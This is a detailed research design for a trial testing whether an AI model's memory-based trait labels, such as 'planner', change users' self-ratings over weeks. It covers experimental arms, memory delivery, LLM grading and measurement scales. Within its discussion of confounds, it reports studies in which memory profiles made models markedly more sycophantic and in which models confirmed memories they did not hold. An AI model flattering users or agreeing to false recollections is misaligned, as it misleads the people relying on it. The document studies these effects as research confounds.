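An assistant with "User is a planner" in its memory can call the user a planner, and it can also give her the kind of answers a planner would want. Most assistants would probably do both, so the assistant in the basic three-arm trial does too. But a user who receives hour-by-hour schedules for eight weeks might start to think of herself as a planner without ever being called one, and that wouldn't count as adopting the label. To separate the two effects, the researchers can randomize the label and the tailored answers independently. If the user asks about two free days in Lisbon, the four possible replies look like this.

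| | Replies use the trait | Replies ignore the trait |
|---|---|---|
| **Label voiced** | "Since you're a planner, here's an hour-by-hour schedule." | "You're a planner, I know. Here are some things to see." |
| **Label not voiced** | An hour-by-hour schedule, without comment | A list of things to see |

The researchers would run each of the first three cells twice, once with "planner" and once with "improviser". The last cell needs only one arm, because the two versions would be identical if the assistant neither voices nor uses the trait. That makes seven arms. Within each of the first three cells, the researchers would calculate the difference in self-rated planning between the planner and improviser versions. Suppose this difference is 0.6 when the assistant voices and uses the trait, 0.3 when it only voices it, and 0.1 when it only uses it.

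| Comparison | Invented result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced only | 0.3 | The effect of hearing the label when the replies don't reflect it |
| Used only | 0.1 | The effect of tailored replies without the label |
| Both, minus used only | 0.5 | What saying the label adds if the assistant already tailors its replies |
| Both, minus voiced only | 0.3 | What tailored replies add to the label |
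| Both, minus voiced only, minus used only | 0.2 | Whether the label and the tailoring strengthen each other |

The results relevant to adoption are the voiced-only result and the effect of adding the label to tailored replies (0.5 here). Snyder and Swann's noise-weapon experiment gives some reason to expect the label and the tailoring to strengthen each other, because the label would give a user who has been following schedules grounds to see that habit as part of her character.

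In the voiced-only cell, the assistant might seem insincere because it calls someone a planner and then ignores that label. In the used-only cell, a user may work out why she keeps getting schedules. The schedules could then work as an unspoken label, like the targeted adverts that Summers and colleagues tested. The researchers should therefore ask people in every cell, at the end of the trial, what they think the assistant believed about them.

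The assistant may also fail to do what its cell requires. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations of personalized assistants hadn't checked both whether the model remembered a preference and whether it acted on that same preference. The researchers should read a sample of the conversations to see whether the replies in the "used" cells differ from the others. They also need a rule for direct requests. If someone in the "neither" cell asks for an hour-by-hour schedule, the assistant should provide one.

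### Arms that answer narrower questions

If the trial finds an effect, people will ask whether it depends on the label coming from an AI. To test this, researchers could add a pair of arms in which the same two labels come from a human coach who has read the chats, or are presented as the result of a questionnaire. The messages should arrive equally often and at similar moments in all arms, because a coach who writes once can't be compared fairly with an assistant that repeats the label a dozen times. The explanation of where the label came from should match too, unless that is what the researchers want to study.

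Another pair of arms could describe behaviour without using a trait word. The assistant might tell one group "you've asked me for four checklists this month" and the other "you've asked me for four last-minute ideas this month", as long as each statement is true. Kraut's charity experiment lacked this comparison. If the descriptions change self-ratings as much as the labels do, the trait word adds little.

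The assistant also needs to remember something about people in the no-label arm. In a small robot experiment reported in *M2HRI* (2026), participants rated robots with long-term memory as far more aware of their preferences than robots without it, and as somewhat more natural to talk to. If the assistant remembered nothing about people in the no-label arm, a comparison with the labelled arms would mix the effect of the label with the effect of feeling known. The assistant could store and mention neutral facts, such as that the user lives in Leeds and has two cats. Adding an arm with no memory would show how much feeling known matters by itself.

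### Four kinds of random assignment

So far, the researchers have randomly assigned the label each person hears, regardless of what that person is like. They could randomize other things, and the choice affects what the results can show.

**A false label.** The researchers could tell habitual improvisers that they are planners. Because this label contradicts the evidence about them, a lasting change toward it would be hard to explain as a conclusion they were about to reach anyway. But failing to find a change would be weak evidence about ordinary labels, which usually have some basis. According to Dickson and Kelly, people can often tell specific false feedback from true feedback. Their example of a statement few would accept is "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey." A false label might therefore mainly test whether users notice mistakes. It also raises the most serious ethical questions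 of the four.

**Whether the assistant states a true label.** The researchers find people whose chats and self-ratings both indicate that they are planners, and randomize whether the assistant tells them so. Nobody hears anything false, and the result applies directly to what companies do now. But the comparison group hears no label, so any effect could come from the compliment rather than the label itself. The researchers can reduce this problem by having the assistant tell that group something equally pleasant and true about an unrelated trait.

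True labels may also leave little room for change. In Balla-Elliott's model, information that matches what a person already believes doesn't change the belief. But there is some evidence that such labels can change how people see themselves. García-Arch and colleagues found that feedback had much more influence when it pushed people's views of themselves further in the direction they already leaned. In the last experiment of *Self‐concept clarity and responsiveness to false feedback*, only students with a clear view of their own helpfulness rated themselves as more helpful after hearing that they were. A true label might therefore lead someone who thinks she is fairly organized to think she is very organized.

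**Which of several plausible labels the assistant uses.** Many people book flights months ahead but cook whatever is in the fridge. An assistant could honestly call such a person a planner or an improviser, so researchers can randomize which label it uses. This design still compares opposite labels, leaves room for self-views to change in either direction, and resembles how a real assistant generalizes from part of someone's life. Researchers have to decide which labels are plausible before assigning participants to arms, since otherwise they might judge plausibility differently in each arm. The result would apply only to people with mixed evidence for the trait and wouldn't show how labels affect people with firm self-views.

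This should probably be the main design. The planner trial already comes close to it, because "planner" is an ambiguous label for most adults and the initial ratings identify the exceptions.

**Deleting traits that an assistant already holds.** The researchers could recruit people who have used an assistant for a year, find the traits in its memory, and delete them for a random half of the participants. People may have heard these labels many times, and the researchers don't have to invent any. If self-ratings drift away from the labels after deletion, the labels had been helping to maintain the self-ratings.

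If nothing changes, however, the labels may never have had any effect, or users may have adopted them so fully that they no longer needed reminders. Since adoption should persist after the labels stop, a removal experiment is poorly suited to detecting it. Deletion may also be unreliable. Nine people who tried the companion agent described in *PAIR* (2026) reported corrections that didn't last or said they eventually stopped correcting it. An assistant that rebuilds its memory from old chats could infer the same trait again within days. Deleting a trait also ends the tailoring, and users may notice that the answers have got worse. It would be cleaner to leave the trait in memory and randomize whether the assistant may mention it.

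### Randomizing several traits within one person

Researchers could choose several traits and randomize, separately for each person, which ones the assistant labels. It might tell one user that she is a planner but say nothing about her sense of humour. The researchers could then compare each person's labelled traits with their unlabelled ones.

Psychologists often use this design in the laboratory. In *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits*, students in Berlin and Beijing played a board game with four others. They then rated themselves on 80 traits before and after seeing what they believed was the average opinion of three of those players. García-Arch and colleagues used the same approach, and their work shows why the choice of traits matters. In their first experiment, the odds that participants would say a trait described them were about 18 times higher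 for positive traits than for negative ones. Positive feedback therefore usually agreed with what people already thought, so earlier studies may have concluded that people prefer praise when they actually prefer feedback that matches their self-image. In the next experiment, the researchers drew equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable self-judgments from each person before assigning the feedback.

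Within-person comparisons are more precise because they remove stable differences between people, such as a habit of giving oneself high marks for everything. Suppose that half the variance in ratings comes from these differences and half is specific to the trait and the occasion. If *N* people each rate one labelled and one unlabelled trait, the within-person estimate has a quarter of the variance of a comparison between two arms of *N*/2 people, so it could reach the same precision with a quarter of the participants. In practice the advantage is smaller, because the planner trial also measures everyone at the start, which removes many of the same differences.

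The risk is that a label for one trait changes how people see another. Elder, Davis and Hughes (2023), in *A Fluid Self-Concept*, studied this with 46 students, who believed that an admissions committee had watched their recorded interviews and rated them on 148 positive traits. The students rated themselves on each trait, saw the committee's supposed rating, and later rated themselves again. The researchers also had a map of which traits people think depend on which others, based on a separate group's answers.

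The researchers compared several models of how the students learned from the feedback. One assumed that feedback on a trait affected expectations only within its own cluster of related traits. Another let the feedback spread across the whole map and weaken with distance, so that a trait *d* steps away changed by 1/(1 + *d*) as much as the trait that received the feedback. The spreading model fitted much better, scoring 4,390 against 4,939 on a measure where lower is better. The fit improved slightly when feedback spread only toward the traits that the rated trait was thought to depend on. The experiment may exaggerate how far labels spread, because the computer was programmed to give related traits similar feedback and students could learn that pattern.

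Spillover biases a within-person comparison because the label also changes the unlabelled trait used as the baseline. If "planner" raises self-rated planning by 0.4 and self-rated punctuality by 0.1, the difference is 0.3, which understates the label's effect on planning. The comparison could also overstate the effect, for instance if someone who hears that she is a planner decides that she can't be very creative. In the spreading model, even the most distant traits on the map, three steps away, changed by a quarter as much as the labelled one, though this figure comes from the formula the researchers chose and not from a measurement of distant traits. There is also a practical limit on how many traits an eight-week trial can label in each person, because an assistant that keeps telling someone she is a planner, a good listener and a cautious spender will soon sound generic.

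For these reasons, the planner trial makes its main comparison between people and uses a few traits the labels don't mention as a check. Self-ratings on a trait unrelated to planning, such as being funny, should be about the same in the planner and improviser arms. If people called planners also rate themselves as much funnier, the labels probably weren't equally flattering, or something else differed between the arms. Traits close to planning, such as being orderly or punctual, are worth measuring too, but a difference there suggests that the label's effect spilled over and isn't evidence against that effect.

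## Delivering the label through the assistant's memory

Assigning a participant to the planner arm has no effect until the assistant calls her a planner. Delivering that label depends on a database, a set of instructions and a language model that doesn't always follow them. Researchers need to control each step and record what happened.

The closest precedent is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked with a chatbot on five consecutive days about their relationships. For one randomly chosen group, a language model turned each person's intake questionnaire into a plain-English summary, with phrases such as "often worries or feels stressed" in place of a high neuroticism score. The researchers put the summary into the chatbot's instructions and told the chatbot to reflect it in its suggestions without stating it. The planner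 trial can copy most of this procedure, but it needs to tell the assistant to state the traits.

### From random assignment to the log

A program assigns each person to an arm after she completes the first self-ratings. It saves the assignment in a table that only the assistant's software can read, so the staff who collect later ratings don't know each person's arm.

The software then writes the entry. It should wait until the person's third conversation, because few people would believe an assistant that described their character in its first reply. The entries might read:

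In the planner arm, the assistant's memory contains the entry "User is a planner. Tends to settle the details in advance." In the improviser arm, the entry is "User is an improviser. Tends to settle the details along the way." In the no-label arm, it is "User lives in Leeds. Has two cats."

The second sentence in the labelled arms explains the label, since the model might otherwise take "improviser" to mean a jazz musician. The researchers should write these two entries themselves and use the same wording for everyone in an arm.

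The entry goes into a field that the assistant can read but not change, separate from its ordinary notes. The memory should work in every arm, so that only the entry's text differs. *Not Forgotten* (2026), an experiment with a robot head, created its comparison condition by shutting down the memory service, so each request for memories failed after five seconds. In a live chat, a delay like that would make one arm noticeably slower.

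Next, the software has to give the entry to the model. Many systems retrieve only the notes that seem relevant to the user's latest message. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress-support chatbot that stores data from a wearable ring. The chatbot ranks statements about the user's body by how well they match her latest message, and marks the top eight as priorities. In the planner trial, this kind of search would probably retrieve "planner" more often than "improviser", because people ask assistants for schedules more often than for spontaneity. Including the entry in every conversation is simpler.

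The model also needs to know when to mention the entry, and it will do so unevenly if left to choose. In the MEM-STRESS study, the chatbot referred to physical activity in 71.8% of sessions, to breathing in 8.0% and to temperature in none. The trial's software should therefore choose the moment and send the model a signal. The instruction might say:

> The profile holds a short note about the user. You may let it shape your suggestions. If the voice signal is on, mention the first line of the note in one short sentence, using its main word, and connect it to something the user has asked you for. Then answer the question. If the signal is off, don't mention the note. Never describe the user's character in any other way. If the user asks for a particular kind of answer, give it, whatever the note says.

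Every arm gets the same instruction, because the instruction itself can affect people's responses. Akbulut and colleagues had a second personalized group, whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In the first session it had nothing to remember, yet people in that group were less inclined to take its advice than people in the control group, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the instructions to personalize may explain the difference, since the control chatbot didn't have them.

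Suppose a participant once asked for a packing list two weeks before a trip, and another time asked for dinner ideas an hour before her guests arrived. She now wants to know what to do with a free Saturday in York. Depending on her arm, the assistant might reply:

The assistant can base the label on a request it remembers: "You wanted that packing list two weeks early. You're a planner, so here's Saturday hour by hour," or "You wanted dinner ideas with an hour to go. You're an improviser, so here are some places to wander into."

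Finally, the software logs the entry, the instruction, the model version, the signal, the full reply and whatever the user wrote next. Akbulut and colleagues also required the model to name, in its reasoning, the personal details it was using. These stated reasons can help explain why a reply went wrong, but they may be incomplete, so scoring should rely on what the user saw.

### Where to run the assistant

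Researchers can build the whole assistant, put their own website and memory around a commercial model (a wrapper), or add the memory entry to the participant's existing account.

| | Control | Realism | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose-built assistant** | Highest, since the researchers run both the model and the memory | Lowest if the answers are worse than people are used to | Participants go back to their usual assistant |
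| **Wrapper** | High for the memory and instructions, lower for the model | Good answers in an unfamiliar interface | The provider processes the messages and may change or retire the model |
| **Participant's own account** | Low, since the company's system decides what to keep and retrieve | Highest | The label mixes with private notes and may outlast the study |

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, couldn't study the memory features of commercial assistants directly, because companies don't make them available through the interface that outside software uses. They used a wrapper instead, a website that passed students' questions to GPT 4.1 Mini. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked it the questions they would normally ask a chatbot. They used it on 10 different days on average, and 63% rated its answers about as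 good as those of their usual models, or better.

That is also a serious obstacle to using participants' own accounts. The researchers would need a participant's login or her help, and if she typed the entry herself, she would know where it came from. The researchers also couldn't see exactly what the company's software had passed to the model.

A wrapper is probably the best choice for the planner trial. Participants may keep using another assistant, which may characterize them in its own way, so the researchers should ask about such use at the end. Akbulut and colleagues found that their results held when they controlled for participants' other AI use.

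### How much labelling each person gets

The dose depends on how often the assistant mentions the label, how directly it does so, and whether it ties the label to something the user did.

A reasonable target is to deliver the label twelve times in eight weeks, with no more than two in any week and never twice in one conversation. The software should turn on the signal only when the user asks about something like a trip, a meal or an errand. More repetition could backfire, because a user who hears "since you're a planner" every day may stop noticing it or find it irritating. When Shimgekar and colleagues read a sample of their conversations closely, they found several in which the chatbot repeated stock phrases about the user's body or brought up the data when she had reported little stress.

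The trial should state the label in the form "You're a planner", because this is the clearest example of a trait label and coders can recognize it with little judgment. "You like to plan ahead" is less direct and describes a habit, and "I know you'll want the times" is the least direct of the three.

Tying the label to a real event gives the user a reason to believe it, as accurate targeting did for the adverts that Summers and colleagues tested. But reminding her of the event could change her view of herself even without the label, so both labelled arms need equally specific reminders. The software should also take the event from the log and give it to the model, because a model that has to find an event itself may invent one.

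The number of times a person hears the label will differ from the number planned. Someone who opens the assistant sixty times gives it more chances to use the label than someone who opens it ten times. She may also be more organized or more trusting, so researchers can't learn whether more labelling has more effect by comparing people who happened to hear the label often with people who didn't. To find out, they could randomly assign some people a target of four mentions and others a target of twelve.

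### Scoring the conversations

The researchers need to know what the assistant said in every conversation, including those in the no-label arm. Coders who don't know which arm a user is in should mark what the assistant says about her in each reply. A program can then compare their marks with each user's assigned arm.

| What the assistant says | Planner arm | Improviser arm | No-label arm |
|---|---|---|---|
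| "You're a planner" | Voiced | Leaked | Leaked |
| "I know you'll want the times settled" | Implied | Leaked | Leaked |
| "You're not much of a planner" | Contradicted | Implied | Leaked |
| "You're an improviser" | Leaked and contradicted | Voiced | Leaked |

"Leaked" means the assistant stated or implied a label that doesn't belong in that person's arm. Coders should also record who used the word first. If a woman in the no-label arm writes "I'm such a planner" and the assistant agrees, that is still a leak, but the software didn't cause it.

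The trial could easily produce a hundred thousand replies, too many to code by hand, so a language model has to grade most of them. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set up such a grader, in this case to detect messages in which a user treats a chatbot as having a mind. Two trained coders labelled eight conversations. The researchers used the first five to write the coding rules and adjust the grader's prompt, and kept the last three as a test. On the test conversations, the coders' agreement for this kind of message was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the model added as a third rater, it was 0.80.

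The test contained only 30 user messages, and six or seven of them were positive examples. A smaller model that the researchers had trained to imitate the grader found four of the six that both coders had marked as positive. With so few positive examples, a grader can miss a third of them and still have a respectable overall agreement rate.

Raw percentages are even more misleading when a label is rare. If 12 of the 400 replies someone receives contain the label, a grader that always answers "not voiced" will be right 97% of the time without finding any of them. For each code, the researchers should report a chance-corrected figure such as alpha or Cohen's kappa, the share of true cases the grader found, and the share of its positive answers that were correct. They should also add replies that are likely to contain labels to the hand-coded sample, so that it includes at least fifty examples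 of each code where that many exist.

Coders should also finish coding before they see the grader's answers. In the MEM-STRESS study, a model labelled the sessions and co-authors confirmed its labels, but people who check an answer tend to accept it if it looks plausible. Implied labels will be the hardest to code. If two people can't agree on whether "I know you'll want the times settled" describes someone's character, a model's score on that code won't mean much.

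### What else the entry changes

The main confound in delivering a label through memory is that the stored line can change the assistant's advice, its tone and how readily it agrees with the user, as well as what it says about her. She might rate herself higher as a planner because the assistant has approved of her decisions for eight weeks, not because it called her a planner.

Jain and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence. They studied sycophancy, which in this part of their study meant giving advice that was too agreeable or flattering. They took ten disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all cases in which the forum had decided that they had. They rewrote each dispute as a question that any student might ask and put it to five models. Each model answered with the question alone, with a participant's two weeks of chats added, and with a memory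 profile that a model had distilled from those chats. An answer counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o judged that it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
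| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and the researchers suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. Two other results support this. Conversations that contained nothing about the user raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. How accurately the model had understood a participant's personality made no significant difference in the two models where the researchers could check this.

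The judge in this study agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of 300 answers (kappa = 0.63). The annotators agreed with one another only 75.2% of the time, so the question was often debatable.

The students also rated political explanations from two of the models. Giving a model a student's chats brought its explanations closer to her views when the model had inferred those views accurately, but not overall. Models seem to need some information about a person to mirror her opinions, but very little to flatter her.

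These numbers may not apply to the model that a new trial uses. The profiles came from a simple method that may differ from what companies do, and GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change. But other work also finds the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models on synthetic conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. Models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that just read the earlier chat. The step that extracts memories from conversations contributed substantially, which is another reason to write the entries by hand. *PersistBench* (2026) extends the definition to traits by counting cases in which a model defers to a user's inferred attributes when they are irrelevant to the question.

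In the planner trial, a general increase in how often the assistant agrees with participants would cancel out between the planner and improviser arms if it were equally large in both, as the effect of a compliment would, but an increase in agreement about planning in particular would not. Suppose a participant refuses to change an itinerary when her friend is tired, then asks the assistant whether she was wrong. The assistant may defend her if "planner" is in its context, but side with the friend if "improviser" is. Over eight weeks, this could make the two arms diverge even if the assistant never voiced a label.

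Before the trial, researchers can measure this by sending the model the same forty questions, half about planning and half about other topics, with each of the three entries. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a similar design with synthetic personas, comparing profiles that match the user with profiles that don't, to separate the effect of a matching identity from the effect of having any persona in the context. If the planner and improviser entries lead to different verdicts on the planning questions, the arms differ in more than the label.

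The two-by-two design varies whether the assistant voices the trait and whether it uses the trait to tailor its advice. This can separate the effect of the label from that of tailored advice, but only if the assistant ignores the trait when it is meant to voice it without using it. Telling a model to ignore a line it can see may not work. It would be safer to have the model write its answer without seeing the memory entry, and have the software add the labelling sentence afterwards. The reply may read a little awkwardly, but the entry can't have influenced the advice.

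### When delivery fails

The simplest failure is that the model never mentions the label. The software can check each reply for the word before sending it and, if the word is missing, ask the model for a second version. If that fails too, it can save the signal for a later conversation. It should follow the same steps in the no-label arm, checking for "Leeds" instead. Some participants may never ask a suitable question, so the assistant can invite everyone to bring it one everyday task a week. People who still don't receive the label stay in their assigned arm for the main analysis.

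If a participant says the label is wrong, the assistant shouldn't argue. It can reply, "Fair enough, I won't call you that", and the software should then turn off the signal permanently. The participant stays in her assigned arm, and her objection is a useful result because Swann's theory predicts that people with firm self-views will object.

The researchers shouldn't invite such corrections after every conversation, because that would draw attention to the label. The companion agent in *PAIR* asked for a correction whenever a user rated its understanding at 4 or below out of 7. Users' moods fell by an average of 0.27 points on a nine-point scale in sessions where they made a correction, and rose by 0.56 in the others. The corrections probably didn't cause this gap, since people make them when a conversation is going badly. But the gap suggests that people who dispute a label will differ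 from those who don't.

A correction may also get lost later. After each evening session, the *PAIR* agent condensed its memory into at most 150 words, which had to cover recurring themes, recent corrections and the previous four days. An old correction could easily drop out of a summary that short. The planner trial should store each correction as a permanent setting that overrides the entry, and a tester should check the next day that the correction still applies.

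The assistant can also save its own inferences through its ordinary memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes agents that accept a user's claim, write it into the user's profile and rely on it in later chats, where they can't see the original conversation. In the planner trial, a participant might politely reply "I suppose I am a planner", and the assistant might save "User identifies as a planner". The profile would then contain this entry as well as the one the researchers wrote. In the improviser arm, a few requests for timetables could lead the assistant to save a note that contradicts the assigned label.

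To prevent this, the ordinary memory should accept only specific facts, such as places, dates and diets, and a nightly check should flag any words about character. In their memory prompt, Akbulut and colleagues illustrate specificity by preferring "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" to "likes fondue". These limits make the memory somewhat less realistic, because commercial assistants generalize about their users.

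A participant can receive a label even when the assistant's memory doesn't contain one. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models will confirm memories that aren't stored. If someone in the no-label arm asks "Didn't you once call me a planner?", the assistant might agree to be helpful. Testers should try questions like this in every arm before the trial starts.

The provider may also update the model during the study. A new version could state the label more often, flatter people more or ignore the signal. Jain and colleagues and Shimgekar and colleagues both used a dated version of GPT 4.1 Mini, which is the right precaution when a provider offers one. The researchers should check that the provider won't retire that version before the last participant finishes, and rerun the forty test questions every week in case something changes anyway. If they have to switch models, they should switch every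 arm on the same day and record which week each participant had reached. Assigning people to all three arms in equal numbers throughout recruitment keeps an update from mainly affecting one arm.

Researchers can find many of these failures before recruiting anyone by having language models play the participants. Yan and colleagues ran 23,400 such conversations. In half of the assistant conditions, the assistant had five everyday facts about the user in memory, but the simulated user didn't know this. Simulated users played by two of the four models asked how the assistant knew these facts in 9.4% and 7.7% of their messages. Without memory, the rate was at most 1.4% for every model. The planner trial's assistant will therefore need a prepared answer to "How do you know that?"

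Simulated users are much less useful for predicting how people will react. Yan and colleagues found that describing a simulated user as anxious about attachment raised the share of messages treating the assistant as having a mind by 24.0 percentage points when one model played the user, but by only 1.6 when another did. Their conversations were also single sessions of at most ten exchanges, so they can't be used to predict the effects of eight weeks of labelling. A simulated user that starts calling itself a planner may only be repeating a word from its context. A pilot should use at least two models as users, and count missed labels, leaks and failed corrections without trying to estimate adoption.

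A short pilot with people should follow. Akbulut and colleagues ran theirs for two days with 119 participants and read the conversations. The personalization worked as intended, but the model sometimes made conversations more emotional than necessary, so the team changed the instructions in every arm. Counting how often the assistant voiced a label wouldn't have revealed this problem. The pilot is also a chance to ask participants whether they noticed the assistant describing them and what they thought of it, since asking in the main trial would give away the study's purpose.

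## Measuring self-reported change over weeks and months

The planner trial asks most participants about themselves six times, on a survey website that is separate from the assistant.

| When | What participants complete | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the start | "Who am I?" task, trait scales, certainty ratings | Sort people into planners, improvisers and people with mixed evidence |
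| Week 0, before random assignment | Trait scales, certainty ratings, a week of daily reports | Set the starting point, and show how answers drift without any label |
| Week 2 | Short trait scales | Catch early reactions, including any that fade |
| Week 4 | Short trait scales | Show whether the effect grows with repetition |
| Week 8 | Everything above | Measure the effect while the assistant still uses the label |
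| Week 12 | Everything above, then questions about the label itself | Show whether the effect lasts |

The week 12 measurement matters most because adoption means a change that outlasts the label, and by then participants have gone a month without hearing it. The software should also delete the injected entry from every arm at the end of week 8. Otherwise the assistant could keep tailoring its advice to the entry, which could sustain an effect the label started.

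The earlier rounds help interpret the week 12 result. Suppose the difference in self-rated planning between the planner and improviser arms, in points on a five-point scale, followed one of these invented patterns.

| Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | The effect built up and mostly lasted, as adoption requires |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | People had to keep hearing the label |
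| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | The novelty wore off |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Probably chance, unless a second trial finds the same |

A month is still a short time for judging whether a change lasts. If the researchers can add a seventh round, they would learn more by running it at six months than during the labelling.

### What to ask

The trait scale should never use the word "planner". If an item read "I am a planner", a participant could agree because she remembered the assistant's phrase, and her answer would measure acceptance of the label.

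A good starting point is the Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2), a questionnaire that Soto and John developed to measure five broad personality traits and 15 narrower ones, called facets. Its 60 items complete the sentence "I am someone who...", and people answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). It is free for research, and Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* recommends the full version over the short ones for most studies. The organization facet has four items:

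- "Tends to be disorganized" (reversed)
- "Is systematic, likes to keep things in order"
- "Keeps things neat and tidy"
- "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up" (reversed)

Because two items count in reverse, someone who agrees with everything ends up in the middle of the scale.

The four items are highly consistent with one another, with an alpha of about .85, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. When 110 students answered again after eight weeks, their two organization scores correlated at .76. That is respectable for such a short scale, but individual scores are still very noisy. The students' scores had a standard deviation of 0.88, so the change in one person's score over eight weeks would have a standard deviation of about 0.88 × √(2 × (1 − 0.76)) = 0.61 points. Someone's score could therefore move half a point through noise alone, so the trial can only support conclusions about averages.

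The facet is also limited for this trial because none of its items is about planning. A woman could come to see herself as someone who plans ahead and still leave her coat on the floor. The researchers should add four planning items in the same format, such as "works out the details of a trip before leaving" and "leaves arrangements open until the day" (reversed). They should first give these items to a few hundred people outside the trial, twice, eight weeks apart, to check that the items are about as consistent and stable as the organization facet. They can then use the average of the four items as the main outcome, and the organization facet to check whether the label also affects tidiness. The BFI-2 can also supply an untouched trait. Its trust facet, with items such as "assumes the best about people", correlated at only .06 with organization in both of the samples that Soto and John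 tested.

After each scale, participants rate how sure they are of their answers. On both Bem's and Swann's accounts, the people who are surest at baseline should move least toward a label that doesn't fit. Certainty may also change when the trait rating doesn't. Someone who already thought she was fairly good at planning may give herself the same score at week 12 and be surer of it.

In the open task, participants complete ten sentences that begin "I am". It has to come before the trait scales, which would otherwise suggest answers. Coders who don't know which arm each participant is in mark each mention of "planner", each mention of planning in other words ("I am the one with the list") and each mention of the opposite. A participant who uses her own words is less likely to be repeating the assistant's phrase. But few people will mention planning. With 300 people in each arm, if 9% of the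 planner arm and 4% of the improviser arm mentioned it, that would be 27 people against 12. The task is therefore better as supporting evidence than as the main outcome.

For the daily reports, participants answer a few yes-or-no questions on seven evenings in a row. They might say whether they decided on dinner before noon, changed an arrangement on the day or phoned a relative. The last question keeps the list from being obviously about planning. Questions about events leave less room for interpretation than questions about character, though people can still misremember or flatter themselves. *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) reports two 16-week experiments in which self-ratings and reports of trait-related daily behaviour both tended to rise among people who wanted to increase a trait.

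At the end of week 12, participants say what they remember the assistant calling them and whether "planner" and "improviser" describe them accurately. These questions reveal what the study is about, so they have to come last.

### How much traits changed in a coaching trial

*PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) is the published plan for a trial that is a useful benchmark. The trial enrolled 1,523 adults, who each chose a trait to increase or decrease. For three months, a chatbot in the PEACH app gave them information, small tasks, feedback and encouragement. A control group waited a month before starting.

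People who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it afterwards, and people who wanted to decrease one rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends, relatives and partners reported a smaller increase (0.35) and no statistically significant decrease. The changes remained three months after the coaching ended, but the control group had started its own coaching after the first month, so there was no longer an untreated group for comparison.

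*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) reports results for each facet separately. Among the 140 people analysed who wanted to become more conscientious, self-rated organization rose by 0.42 standard deviations by the end of the coaching, and three months later it was 0.49 above its starting level. Productiveness rose more, and responsibility didn't change significantly. The observers' ratings showed no significant change in any of the three.

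The effect in the planner trial is likely to be much smaller than in PEACH. PEACH participants had asked to change and spoke to a coach every day, whereas participants in the planner trial hear roughly a dozen passing remarks on a subject they didn't choose. An effect on planning as large as 0.4 standard deviations would be surprising enough to justify checking for a mistake.

It isn't clear how much choosing to change contributes by itself. Hudson (2018) followed people for 15 weeks while they picked weekly challenges, small tasks in line with the trait they wanted. Accepting challenges didn't predict any change in the trait, but completing them did. SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* describes later work by Hudson in which some students unknowingly received challenges for a trait they hadn't chosen. Students who completed more of the conscientiousness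 tasks became more conscientious anyway, but the emotional-stability tasks had no effect, or a negative one, on students who hadn't chosen that trait. This is mildly encouraging for the planner trial, since planning is close to conscientiousness. But nobody can randomize who completes a task, and people who were already changing may have found the tasks easier. The students were also given tasks, whereas a label doesn't give the user a task. If labels work mainly by changing what people do, the daily reports should show a difference too.

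In the PEACH trial, only 36% of those who started filled in the questionnaire at the end of the coaching, and they had been slightly more conscientious at the start than those who dropped out. In a trial about planning, the outcome is therefore related to who returns the questionnaires. Researchers should keep sending questionnaires to people who have stopped using the assistant, and pay more for the week 12 questionnaire than for earlier ones.

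### Accepting the label without changing

Among the 110 PEACH participants who wanted to become more extraverted, agreement with the item containing the trait word, "has an assertive personality", rose by 0.37 points. The other three assertiveness items, which cover acting as a leader, influencing people and letting others take charge, didn't change, so the four-item average rose by only about 0.09 points. People trying to be more outgoing might have liked the word without thinking that they led or influenced anyone more than before. The word's appeal may not explain the whole rise, though, since the observers also reported more assertiveness at the follow-up.

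A participant in the planner arm could show the same pattern. Her scores below are invented, and the reversed items are recoded so that 5 always means more planning or more order.

| | Week 0 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Four planning items | 3, 2, 4, 3 (average 3.0) | 3, 3, 3, 3 (average 3.0) |
| Four organization items | 4, 3, 4, 3 (average 3.5) | 3, 4, 4, 3 (average 3.5) |
| Mentions planning in "I am" sentences | Not asked | No |
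| "'Planner' describes me accurately" | Not asked | 4, agree a little |

The user accepts the label "planner", perhaps because the assistant kept reminding her of a packing list she had requested two weeks early. The label fits that request. But when asked about trips and weekends in general, she answers much as she did before, so on this evidence she hasn't adopted the label.

Her own scores can't rule out another explanation, which is that she now sees herself as more of a planner but has a stricter idea of what working out the details means.

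### Ratings that would have changed anyway

People's answers change between questionnaires even if nobody tries to influence them. They remember what they said last time, get bored, or think about a question for the first time and reconsider. They may also expect to improve because they signed up for a study about improving.

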